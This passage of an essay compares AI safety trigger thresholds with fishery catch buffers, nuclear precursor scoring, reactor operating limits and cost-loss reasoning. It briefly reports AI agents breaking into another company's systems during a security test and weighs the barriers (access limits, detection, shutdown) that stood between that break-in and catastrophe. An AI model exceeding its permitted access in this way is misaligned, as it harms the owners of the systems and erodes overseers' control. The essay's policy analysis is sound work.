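The calculation treats the true limit as the estimate multiplied by an unknown error. The logarithm of that error follows a normal bell curve centred on zero, and sigma is the curve's standard deviation, so a larger sigma means more uncertainty. Managers choose the chance of overfishing that they will accept. The buffer factor is then:

buffer factor = exp(sigma × z)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals that chance. If managers accept a 50% chance, z is zero and the factor is 1, so there is no buffer. Any lower chance makes z negative and reduces the catch.

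A stock might have an estimated overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes. Ralston and colleagues calculated a sigma of 0.36 for well-studied stocks. If managers accept a 45% chance of overfishing, z is about −0.126. Multiplying z by sigma gives −0.045, and the factor is about 0.96, so the boats may catch 9,600 tonnes. If sigma is instead 1.0 and managers accept only a 10% chance, z is about −1.28, the factor is about 0.28, and the boats may catch 2,800 tonnes.

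| Sigma | 45% chance accepted | 40% chance accepted | 10% chance accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (data-rich stock) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.72 (moderate data) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 (illustration) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 1.44 (data-poor stock) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The table shows that a rule can take full account of scientific uncertainty on paper and still restrict very little when managers tolerate a high risk. If they accept a 45% chance of overfishing, a fourfold increase in sigma lowers the factor only from 0.96 to 0.83. If they accept a 10% chance, the same increase lowers it from 0.63 to 0.16.

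The formula also separates the uncertainty of the estimate from the amount of risk to accept, which are easy to confuse. The uncertainty, expressed by sigma, is a scientific question that the council gave to its scientific committee, while the acceptable risk is a policy choice. Fishers who reject the resulting catch limit have to say which of the two numbers they dispute.

Under this rule, poor data also reduce the industry's catch because they increase sigma, so fishing companies have a reason to want better surveys. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar point about AI, where better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

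The buffer is still inexact. Ralston and colleagues call their approach pragmatic and somewhat ad hoc, and they regard 0.36 as a lower bound because it leaves out several sources of error. The council adopted the method anyway for its 2011–12 catch limits, and in 2019 it still set default buffers by category of stock, according to *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019). The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* acknowledges that the right size remains open to debate. Fisheries therefore had an agreed way to act on disputed measurements, which is a more modest achievement than settling the disputes but more useful for AI commitments to copy.

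However, copying it is difficult without the conditions that support it in fisheries. Sigma came from repeated assessments of the same quantity in the same unit. Most of the roughly 90 species in the council's groundfish plan had never been assessed, but managers could borrow a value from the well-studied ones. Fishery scientists can also test a catch rule on simulated stocks before using it. For AI-assisted weapons, researchers have one underpowered trial on models that are now out of date, and no common unit for setting a margin. A catch limit can also fall by 4% or by 72%, whereas a developer that must either release a model or withhold it cannot make a partial cut.

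### Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

As a cruder version of the buffer, AI developers apply the stricter safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, instead of waiting for proof.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4, although its report *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that had reached the relevant threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Earlier models had run under ASL-2, with training to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 called for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate systems that check what users type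 and what the model produces, and block content that could help with weapons.

Anthropic could activate its AI Safety Level 3 protections before it was sure they were needed because it had prepared in advance. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the protections, but the company began to implement them because it expected that later models might. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

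The effect of weak tests depends on how such a rule is worded. If safeguards apply only once a developer has shown that a model is dangerous, weak tests delay them. Under a rule that applies safeguards until the developer has shown that the model is well below the threshold, weak tests bring them forward, so the developer gains from improving the tests. Kasirzadeh argued for this shift in the burden of proof in 2024, along with a larger safety buffer, longer testing and release in stages.

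But "sufficiently far below" isn't defined by a sigma or an accepted chance of error. Anthropic decided how much doubt was enough, and another evaluator could decide differently. METR had no robust measurement of Sol's abilities, and one of its intervals extended to 11,400 hours, yet it judged that the model did not meet the Critical threshold. That judgement also had higher stakes than Anthropic's, since a finding of Critical could halt development. Evaluators are more tempted to find that a model is safely below a threshold when the opposite finding would have more serious consequences.

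Precaution also has a political weakness, which Anthropic has described. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, it activated safeguards while still uncertain and found that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. If a developer can say only that it cannot rule out a danger, a rival can reply that nobody has demonstrated it. Anthropic cited this weak case as one of its reasons for restructuring the policy in 2026.

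The objection has limited force for safeguards that a developer can implement alone. Anthropic's classifiers can block a request for help with a weapon whether or not its competitors accept the reasons for building them. The company reports that it implemented the ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost, and that some other developers have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. It expects the stricter levels to be harder to manage. Some of those safeguards may be impossible without collective action, and a case too weak to persuade outsiders is a serious problem for them.

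Fisheries suggest a way to act when measurements are disputed. Managers do not have to convince each boat owner that a stock is in danger before they apply the buffer. The law requires them to allow for uncertainty, the council has adopted a formula for doing so, and the resulting catch limit covers the whole fishery. Uncertainty affects the limit because the parties agreed beforehand how to account for it.

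An equivalent for AI would need common thresholds and a shared way to measure them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive such thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They note that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. For misuse, they propose estimating expected harm by multiplying the yearly number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it would do, then counting only the harm that AI adds. Their illustrative version for cyberattacks uses estimates of worldwide losses and tests in which models attack a simulated company network, but they had to assume many of the other inputs. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a number.

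## Setting a threshold without past cases to learn from

Most trigger rules begin as guesses that experience later corrects. If the school sets its heat rule at 35°C and a player collapses at 33°C, the threshold was too high. If the rule keeps the players indoors for most of June while a neighbouring school plays outside in the same heat without anyone falling ill, it was probably too low. American stock exchanges changed their circuit breaker's thresholds after it closed the market too readily in 1997, and again after it did nothing during the sudden drop of 2010.

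When a threshold is too high, people find out because harm occurs before it is reached. A threshold that is too low is harder to spot, because the response prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. If a school moves sport into the gym on a hot day, its pupils don't get heatstroke, and only a comparison with a neighbouring school that stayed outside can show whether they would have got it on the pitch.

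AI developers can repeat their tests as often as they like, but they have few harms to compare the results with. Repeating a test shows how consistently a model scores but not which score is dangerous, just as the school nurse wouldn't learn the temperature at which pupils collapse by reading the thermometer every minute.

### Twenty clean releases

A developer that has released many models without a catastrophe might conclude that its thresholds are in the right place. The record is some evidence for this, but a short calculation shows how little. Suppose each release has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that n releases all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

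(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean releases | Upper bound on the chance per release | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A record of 20 releases without a catastrophe is still consistent with a chance of about one in seven that the next release causes one. That figure is an upper bound. Someone can reasonably believe the chance is far lower, but only with evidence beyond this record that the models are safe.

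Counting conversations instead of releases doesn't help. A billion harmless conversations would lower the bound to three in a billion per conversation, but the next billion could still cause three catastrophes on average, the same number as twenty more releases at 15% each.

The calculation is also too favorable to the developer. Newer models can do more than older ones, so the safety of the first 20 is weak evidence that the 21st is safe. Models from one developer share training methods and safeguards, so a single flaw could affect many of them. And a model released last month has had only a month to cause harm.

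### Adding up the parts of an accident

Nuclear engineers had too few meltdowns to estimate their frequency directly, so they developed probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of a rare accident from the rates of smaller failures that happen often enough to measure.

1. List the events that could start an accident, such as the loss of the plant's outside electricity supply.
2. For each one, draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and mark the branches that end in damage to the reactor core.
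3. For each safety system, draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to pumps, valves and human mistakes.
4. Estimate how often each of these fails, using operating records, tests and, where data are missing, expert judgement.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each branch, then add up the branches that end in core damage.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once every 25 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts, so both fail together once in 2,500. If both fail, there is a one-in-ten chance that power returns too late to save the core. Multiplying 25, 2,500 and 10 gives one core-damage accident in about 625,000 years, which is too rare to measure by waiting for accidents to happen.

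But both generators may run on the same fuel. If a bad batch stops both once in 500 attempts, the accident becomes six times as likely. The method accounts for this only if the analyst thinks of the fuel, and nothing in the result shows when the analyst has missed it.

To use this method, AI evaluators would need a list of the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and data on the steps in each. Anterola and colleagues proposed an expected-harm model for misuse with much the same structure. It multiplies the number of attempts by their chance of success and the damage they do. If an attack needs several stages, they multiply the chances of success at each stage, as along a branch of an event tree. If attackers can choose between routes, success on any one is enough, so extra routes raise the overall chance of success.

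In their illustration for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them succeed, and each success does $4 million in damage, for a total of $100 billion. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, available to any paying developer, adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of which succeed, for another $12 billion in damage. Across all ten types of attack, the model adds $67.9 billion a year. Restricting it to vetted users cuts that to $0.32 billion, but they assumed the size of the cut.

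The 60% figure comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimates for the separate stages of such an attack, they got 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the discrepancy but do not resolve it.

Their proposed cyber threshold does not rest on these harm estimates, which is fortunate. They compare the added harm with $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. But the law counts damage from a single incident, while they count a year's total. By their calculation, even a model that never completes the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion in harm a year, almost all of it through common crimes such as phishing. A $1 billion limit would therefore have applied to much weaker models.

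Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on a change in test results. They propose stricter safeguards once a model's rate of completing a simulated 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. The budget matters because models complete more of the attack when they have more computing power. No model had completed all 32 steps before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six.

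"Distinguishable from zero" means that the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. This wording was chosen so that a single lucky run could not decide the result. However, with the type of interval specified, even one success puts the lower end above zero, so a lucky run still decides the result.

Models that fail every time pose a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues list several models with no completions in ten attempts as having a success rate below 5%. By the same arithmetic as for clean releases, ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Evaluators would need 59 failures in a row to bring the bound below 5%. They can pay for the computing time to run those attempts, but nobody can arrange another 39 releases to test whether one ends in catastrophe.

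Anterola and colleagues found that the method could not yet produce a threshold for biological weapons. Investigators of cybercrime can count attempts, successes and losses, and correct an estimate that turns out wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that none of these can be observed, so nobody can check the method's estimates against experience. The calculation still helps show which stages to test. Most existing tests cover planning, but an attacker has to get through every stage, so an AI model that makes planning much easier may barely raise the overall chance of success while the laboratory work remains hard.

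The best evidence would come from trials that cover the whole process, but only Anthropic had run anything close to one. Its trials with experts gave an uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later dip may be noise.

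### Scoring near misses

Engineers can learn things from a reactor's near-accidents that they cannot learn from years of safe operation. An accident precursor is an event that would have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. In 1978, a committee reviewing an early risk assessment of American reactors recommended that analysts use the assessment's methods to study precursors. The following year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, set up a precursor programme that summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

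The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works.

1. Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. A national laboratory screens the reports for warning signs, such as the failure of a safety system, and sets aside about 85% of them.
2. An analyst reviews the rest and drops any that a rough calculation shows to be minor.
3. For the others, the analyst takes the plant's risk model, enters the failures that really happened, and calculates the chance that core damage would have followed.
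4. An event with a chance of at least one in a million is a precursor. At one in a thousand it is a significant precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

Suppose the plant with two generators loses outside power, and one generator fails to start. Both failures have happened, so their probability is now 1. Core damage would also require the second generator to fail, which happens once in 50 attempts, and power not to return in time, which has a one in ten chance. Multiplying these gives a probability of two in a thousand. The event is a significant precursor even though the second generator starts and the plant is unharmed.

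The programme also scores faults found before they cause an accident, such as the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio. For each one, an analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

A regulator can learn far more from near misses than from meltdowns. The NRC tests whether precursors are becoming more or less common, and uses them to correct its risk models. According to NRC (1999), one of the agency's goals was to have no more than one significant precursor a year. This goal resembles a trigger threshold, and the regulator can check it without waiting for a meltdown.

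Weaknesses in the risk model also affect the scores. If the model leaves out a route to disaster, an event that nearly led to disaster by that route gets a low score or none.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. The break-in did harm, but for setting thresholds about catastrophe it is more useful as a precursor. An analyst using the NRC's method would take the failures that occurred as given and list the barriers that remained between the break-in and a catastrophe. These might include limits on what the agents could reach, the chance that someone would notice them, and the ability to shut them down. The analyst would then estimate how likely each barrier was to fail.

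AI has no agreed accident model to supply those estimates. One analyst might put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in ten million. On the NRC's scale, the break-in would be a significant precursor by the first estimate and not a precursor by the second. A single incident is also little evidence of how often such incidents happen unless developers disclose how many similar tests ended without one. Reactor analysts can calculate a rate by dividing the number of precursors by years of operation, which anyone can count.

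AI incident reports are worth collecting even before the missing model exists. The nuclear programme's first major study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), examined events from 1969 to 1979, most of which happened before the programme existed. This was possible because operators had filed reports. AI incident reports could be useful in the same way, and Anterola and colleagues expect the reporting that California and the European Union require to improve their estimates. To be useful for this, a report would need to record which safeguards held as well as which failed.

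### Testing a rule on simulated fish

Fishery managers can test a trigger rule on a computer before using it in a real fishery. The method, called management strategy evaluation, simulates the whole process, from the survey of the stock to the boats' response to the catch limit. *Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) sets out the procedure.

1. Managers turn their aims into quantities, such as the average catch and the effect on the size of the stock.
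2. Scientists build several models of the fishery, each of which represents a different way the world might be. One might assume a single breeding population and another might assume two.
3. Managers and fishers propose rules that they could realistically apply.
4. The computer runs each rule in each model. Every simulated year, the rule receives imperfect survey data and sets a catch limit, the boats fish, and the stock grows or shrinks before the next survey.
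5. Managers compare the results and choose a rule that does acceptably well across the plausible models.

The rule uses only the survey, not the true number of simulated fish. The simulation also includes feedback, since a rule that allows too much fishing one year can reduce the catch after the poor survey that follows. Punt and colleagues point out that projections with a fixed catch overestimate risk because they leave out such corrections.

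The method has been in use for decades. South Africa first used it to choose catch rules for anchovy, and the International Whaling Commission has used it since the late 1980s. In 2011, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted a simulation-tested rule for a badly depleted stock. While that rule was in force, the CCSBT estimated the spawning stock at 13% of its unfished size, up from 9% in 2014. The increase can't all be credited to the rule, because the commission also found unusually large numbers of young fish and thought the stock might be more productive than it had believed in 2011. As of 2021, the commission's rule was meant to give a 70% chance of restoring the stock to 20% of its original spawning biomass by 2035, according to growAG's *Determining if the CCSBT Management Procedure sufficiently demonstrates sustainability credentials*.

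A toy example shows how the method could help with AI thresholds. Suppose a developer's successive models have true abilities of 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110 on some scale, and a model becomes dangerous at 100. The developer doesn't know whether its tests are accurate or understate ability by 15 points because of poor elicitation. It is considering two rules, one requiring safeguards at a score of 90 and the other at 75.

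| Rule | If the tests are accurate | If the tests read 15 points low |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at a score of 90 | Start with the model at 90 | Start with the model at 110, after a dangerous release |
| Safeguards at a score of 75 | Start with the model at 80 | Start with the model at 90 |

The lower threshold prevents a dangerous release in both cases, but if the tests turn out to be accurate, the developer has to put one extra release under safeguards. The developer can see this without a catastrophe to learn from and without knowing which case is real. A serious version of this comparison would also have to simulate how people respond to the rule, including developers that test less thoroughly as they approach the threshold.

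It would also need believable models, which are much harder to get. Fishery scientists ideally fit theirs to data from the real fishery, but for AI almost no data connect test scores with harm. Punt and colleagues warn that a badly conducted evaluation can be less useful than the older practice of making one best assessment and adding ad hoc advice. The method could still be worth using just to identify rules that will not work, which they list as one of its main purposes. A threshold that fails in most of the situations its own designers consider plausible is a poor choice, even if nobody can say which situation is real.

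Time is also a constraint. *When to conduct, and when not to conduct, management strategy evaluations* (Walter, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) estimates that one or two analysts can complete a simple evaluation in two to 12 months. An evaluation that involves the affected groups throughout takes at least six to 36 months, and the paper recommends it mainly for decisions that will bind people. Anthropic revises its policy so often that it could easily replace a rule before a full evaluation of that rule was finished.

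Conditions that nobody simulated can arise even when a rule has been well tested. Punt and colleagues therefore recommend an "exceptional circumstances" provision that specifies when managers may override the rule. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has one for Atlantic bluefin tuna, which applies, among other cases, when evidence shows that the stock is in a state the simulations had not treated as plausible. According to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), a summary labelled as generated by ChatGPT, the commission's scientists could not agree in 2025 on whether a new genetic estimate of the western stock met that condition. AI evaluators would probably face such disputes more often, since each new model may have abilities that no simulation included. Their rule would have to specify which safeguards apply until they agree.

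## Irreversible and recoverable harms

Someone has to decide what to do with a model while evaluators still disagree about whether it is dangerous. That decision depends partly on which mistake would be easier to correct. A developer that withholds a harmless model for a month can still release it afterwards, but it cannot take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that AI developers should respond early. They call for thresholds with adequate margins of safety and note that other industries capable of irreversible harm already face rigorous standards. But irreversibility alone doesn't justify an early trigger, because the case also depends on the likelihood of the harm, the downsides of responding, and whether waiting would provide more information.

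### Degrees of irreversibility

Most harms are partly reversible, so the useful questions are how much of the damage people can undo, what that would cost, and how soon they would notice it. Noticing early matters because many remedies stop working after a while. A football player with heatstroke will usually recover if someone gets him into an ice bath within minutes, but he may not if nobody finds him for an hour.

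| Event | What people can undo | Cost of undoing it | How soon they notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless market halt | Nearly everything, once trading resumes | Some delayed trades | Immediately |
| Bank failure | Losses on insured deposits, but often not the loss of the bank | Large payouts | Often after losses have built up for years |
| Collapsed fish stock | Often the collapse itself, if fishing stops in time | Years or decades of small catches | Late, because surveys are imprecise |
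| Reactor accident | Some of the contamination, none of the deaths | Billions of dollars | Within hours, though the damage that leads to it may stay hidden for years |
| Published model weights | Nothing, once other people have copies | No payment can recall every copy | The release immediately, misuse perhaps never |
| Engineered pathogen | None of the deaths, though early action can limit the spread | Possibly a worldwide emergency | Days or weeks after release |

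Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, though not a harm in itself. Afterwards, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, watch how people use it or add a safeguard, and so loses the means of limiting any harm the model might later cause.

Irreversibility is also part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where the last of the five criteria a risk must meet is that it be "instantaneous or irremediable". An instantaneous harm can still be remedied, as when a cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity and engineers restore it. OpenAI calls the risk from AI self-improvement potentially irremediable because capabilities might advance too fast for its oversight to keep up.

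A risk that fails this criterion gets no threshold, and therefore no trigger. The risk most likely to be left out is a slow harm that people could have stopped if they had noticed it in time, because nobody feels it immediately and a remedy exists on paper. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects more generally that the framework covers only specific, named threats that meet all five of OpenAI's criteria.

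### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. Suppose a response costs C, and without it there is a chance p of a loss L. Responding costs C for certain, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Responding is therefore cheaper when:

p > C / L

If moving football practice into the gym is a loss of 1 and a case of heatstroke is a loss of 100, the school should move practice whenever the chance of heatstroke exceeds 1%. If an ice bath can undo 90% of the harm, the loss from heatstroke falls to 10, and the school can wait until the chance exceeds 10%.

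That assumes the nurse always notices in time. If she does so only half the time, the average loss is 55, halfway between 10 and 100.

| Situation | Average loss from heatstroke | Respond above |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery possible | 100 | 1% |
| 90% recoverable, always noticed in time | 10 | 10% |
| 90% recoverable, noticed in time half the time | 55 | 1.8% |

A remedy loses most of its benefit when a problem is detected late. If a developer argues for a later trigger because it can fix problems after release, it should show that it would find them quickly.

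The rule also assumes that the response prevents the whole loss. If the response prevents only half, the first threshold doubles to 2%. Averages are also a questionable guide to catastrophes, because a society that loses nearly everything once cannot make up the loss over later decisions. Many people would want to respond at a lower probability than the rule sets.

For AI, the rule is more useful for comparing triggers than for deciding where to set them. It implies that a harm with no remedy needs an earlier trigger than an equally large harm with a good remedy, but it cannot be used to work out which test score corresponds to a 1% chance of catastrophe.

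### The value of keeping a choice open

The cost-loss rule treats the decision as final, but a developer can often wait and decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that being able to wait changes the calculation when one choice is irreversible. A government that leaves a valley wild can still dam it next year, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If the government will learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

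Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Publishing the weights brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 50 if it is not. A year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefit to 8. The developer could also offer the model through its own servers. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer would discover this and withdraw it after a loss of 5.

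| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +10 | −50 | +4 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | +8 | 0 | +7.2 |
| Offer it on the developer's servers now | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |

Publishing now has a positive average value, so a developer choosing only between publishing now and never publishing would publish. Waiting has a higher average value, and a release that the developer can reverse has the highest, even though the model and the chance of danger are the same in every row.

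The argument for waiting fails if the developer learns nothing. After a year without useful tests, it would face the same gamble with a smaller benefit, worth only 2.2 on average. The slow laboratory trials in biology showed that this is a practical problem for AI. Some flaws also appear only when many people use a model, so withholding it delays their discovery. The developer may then learn more from a limited, reversible release than from a pause.

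### Reactor operating limits

Nuclear power has the closest precedent for responding early to a possible irreversible harm. Every American reactor's licence includes technical specifications that limit how the operator may run the plant. The federal regulation *Technical specifications* (eCFR) requires several kinds of limit.

A nuclear reactor's safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. Automatic devices must act before the reactor reaches a safety limit. Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment and performance needed to run the reactor safely. An operator that fails to meet one must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the technical specifications permit.

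The remedies have deadlines. In its model specifications for reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, NRC gives the operator one hour to restore the containment, the structure that would hold in radioactive material after an accident. If the air inside it is merely too hot, the operator has eight hours. Where no remedy applies, or the operator fails to complete one and the specifications give no further instruction, a general clock starts:

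1. Within 1 hour, the operator begins to shut down.
2. Within 7 hours, the reactor is in hot standby, with the nuclear chain reaction stopped.
3. Within 13 hours, it has cooled to hot shutdown.
4. Within 37 hours, it is in cold shutdown.

The operator can stop the clock by fixing the problem. Skipping a required test doesn't keep the clock from starting, because the operator must treat the limit as unmet once a short grace period ends, even if the equipment is working.

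These rules can shut down a reactor that is running normally and may never have had an accident. The shutdown is tolerable because the operator can restart the reactor, which it could not do after a meltdown.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to deal with a plant that had probably crossed a limit, though nobody could prove it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, describes the case. That spring, inspectors at a different plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found large cracks in several of the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. If a crack ran all the way round a tube, the pressure could blow the tube out, and the reactor would lose cooling water. In August the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

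The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March.

Davis-Besse's specifications allowed no leak through the tubes. The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracks and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But NRC staff believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for violating the specifications, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the plant down. The staff instead drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. In a memo that autumn, they wrote that FirstEnergy had not justified a delay and that the order would require the plant to stop by 31 December.

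The NRC never issued the order. At the end of November, officials told FirstEnergy about it and asked whether the company could do anything to change their minds. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling in an accident. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing", and the operator turned out to have other duties. The agency accepted the offer within days. In 28 years it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, after finding control room staff asleep.

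FirstEnergy found cracked tubes after the February shutdown, as the NRC had expected. On 7 March it also found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. Engineers had not designed the lining to hold pressure, and it had bulged and shown signs of cracking.

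The NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted two to 13 months beyond 16 February. FirstEnergy had originally planned to shut the plant down only about two weeks before the early end of that range. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the company about $640 million. The leak was an estimated 0.025 gallons a minute. The specifications allowed 40 times as much leakage from unidentified sources, so routine measurements could easily miss it.

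Whether the NRC was wrong to delay is still arguable. Its inspector general, the agency's internal investigator, concluded that the NRC delayed largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of the commissioners. He argued that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern in the short delay and had predicted the cracks correctly, and that it was unfair to judge them by corrosion they did not know about. According to ENR, the inspector general's office stood by its findings but denied having concluded that staff sacrificed public safety. GAO found no records that could settle whether money had influenced the decision.

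The cost-loss rule gives some support to the NRC's decision. Its staff calculated that seven more weeks of operation would add about a 1 in 200,000 chance of damage to the reactor core. If an early shutdown cost an illustrative $10 million, it would be worth the money only if such damage would cost more than $2 trillion.

But the calculation considered only cracked tubes and left out corrosion. GAO's consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated the corrosion, since French plants had identified the problem during the previous decade. The NRC had concluded in 1994 that a leak through a cracked tube could corrode the lid, but thought dangerous damage would take at least six years. Staff also never estimated the uncertainty in their figure, and the consultants believed it was large enough to make the figure of questionable value. Even without the corrosion, the estimated risk was ten times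 the level that the agency's guidance suggested for relaxing a technical specification.

The option-value argument favours the shutdown more clearly. An inspection would have replaced a doubtful estimate of the lid's condition with direct knowledge, and the company could have restarted the reactor afterwards if it was sound.

### How early an AI trigger should be

Davis-Besse supports the case for responding early to irreversible harms, but it also shows that an early deadline is not enough. The NRC set its deadline well before the lid would have failed, but then negotiated, partly because it had no guidance on how much evidence a shutdown required. GAO recommended writing such guidance, and the NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient. AI developers and their evaluators could easily face the same problem, since their tests often leave room to argue that nobody has proved a model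 crossed the threshold. One protection, suggested by the rule on missed reactor tests, is to require a developer that hasn't completed a required test to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

The argument for an early trigger is strongest when the decision is whether to publish the weights of a model that might help someone create a new pathogen. Publication can't be undone, and OpenAI warns that such a pathogen could kill millions of people and that society has few safeguards against it. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can require a new assessment, even for an existing model. The framework also suggests that testers retrain the model before assessing it, because an attacker with the weights could do the same.

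A later trigger may be reasonable for harms that people can repair. If users find a way past the safeguards of a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can fix the problem for everyone at once. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can often patch it, but a patch doesn't recover stolen data or protect organisations that fail to install it. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, so protection against theft needs an earlier trigger than protection against misuse by customers. OpenAI's High threshold reflects this by requiring security controls first.

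The harder objection is that a pause may be irreversible too, if a less careful developer takes the lead and keeps it. The cost-loss rule can include this possibility in the cost of responding. Suppose, as before, that a pause costs 1 and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost 100. If the pause also has a 5% chance of permanently losing the lead, and that loss would cost 20, the expected cost of pausing is 2 and the trigger rises from 1% to 2%. If the chance of losing the lead is 50%, the expected cost is 11 and the trigger rises to 11%.

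So the objection can justify a much later trigger for halting development, if the lead is that fragile. It is a much weaker argument against preparing safeguards or protecting the weights, which a developer can do while development continues. OpenAI's framework already separates these responses to some extent. The company commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before formally deciding that it has, but halts development only at Critical.

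## Fixed and moving reference points

A developer can set its trigger early and still respond late if it measures each model against a baseline that keeps rising. A threshold such as "twice as much help with a weapon" depends on the baseline, and AI companies use several.

### Absolute, frozen and moving baselines

The school's heat rule has an absolute threshold. Practice moves indoors at 35°C, whatever other summers were like.

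The school could instead move practice indoors when noon is 11°C hotter than the average June noon of the 1990s. That threshold is relative to a fixed baseline. If the 1990s average was 24°C, the threshold is always 35°C.

A third version compares the noon temperature with the average of the last ten Junes, which is a moving baseline. Once that average has risen to 27°C, the team practises outdoors until the temperature reaches 38°C, even though the wording of the rule is the same and pupils still collapse at much the same temperature. A moving baseline has some merit because people who are used to heat tolerate it better, but they can adapt only up to a point.

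AI companies use all three. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which has replaced the 2024 text of Google DeepMind's framework, measures uplift "relative to a baseline without generative AI". The other companies mostly prefer dates.

| Kind | Threshold or provision | What the company compares a model with |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | OpenAI, cyberattacks, Critical | Nothing. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
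| Frozen | Google, weapons and cyberattacks | A world without generative AI |
| Frozen | OpenAI, biology, High | The tools of 2021 |
| Frozen | OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Its own researchers and rate of progress in 2024 |
| Frozen | Anthropic, novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
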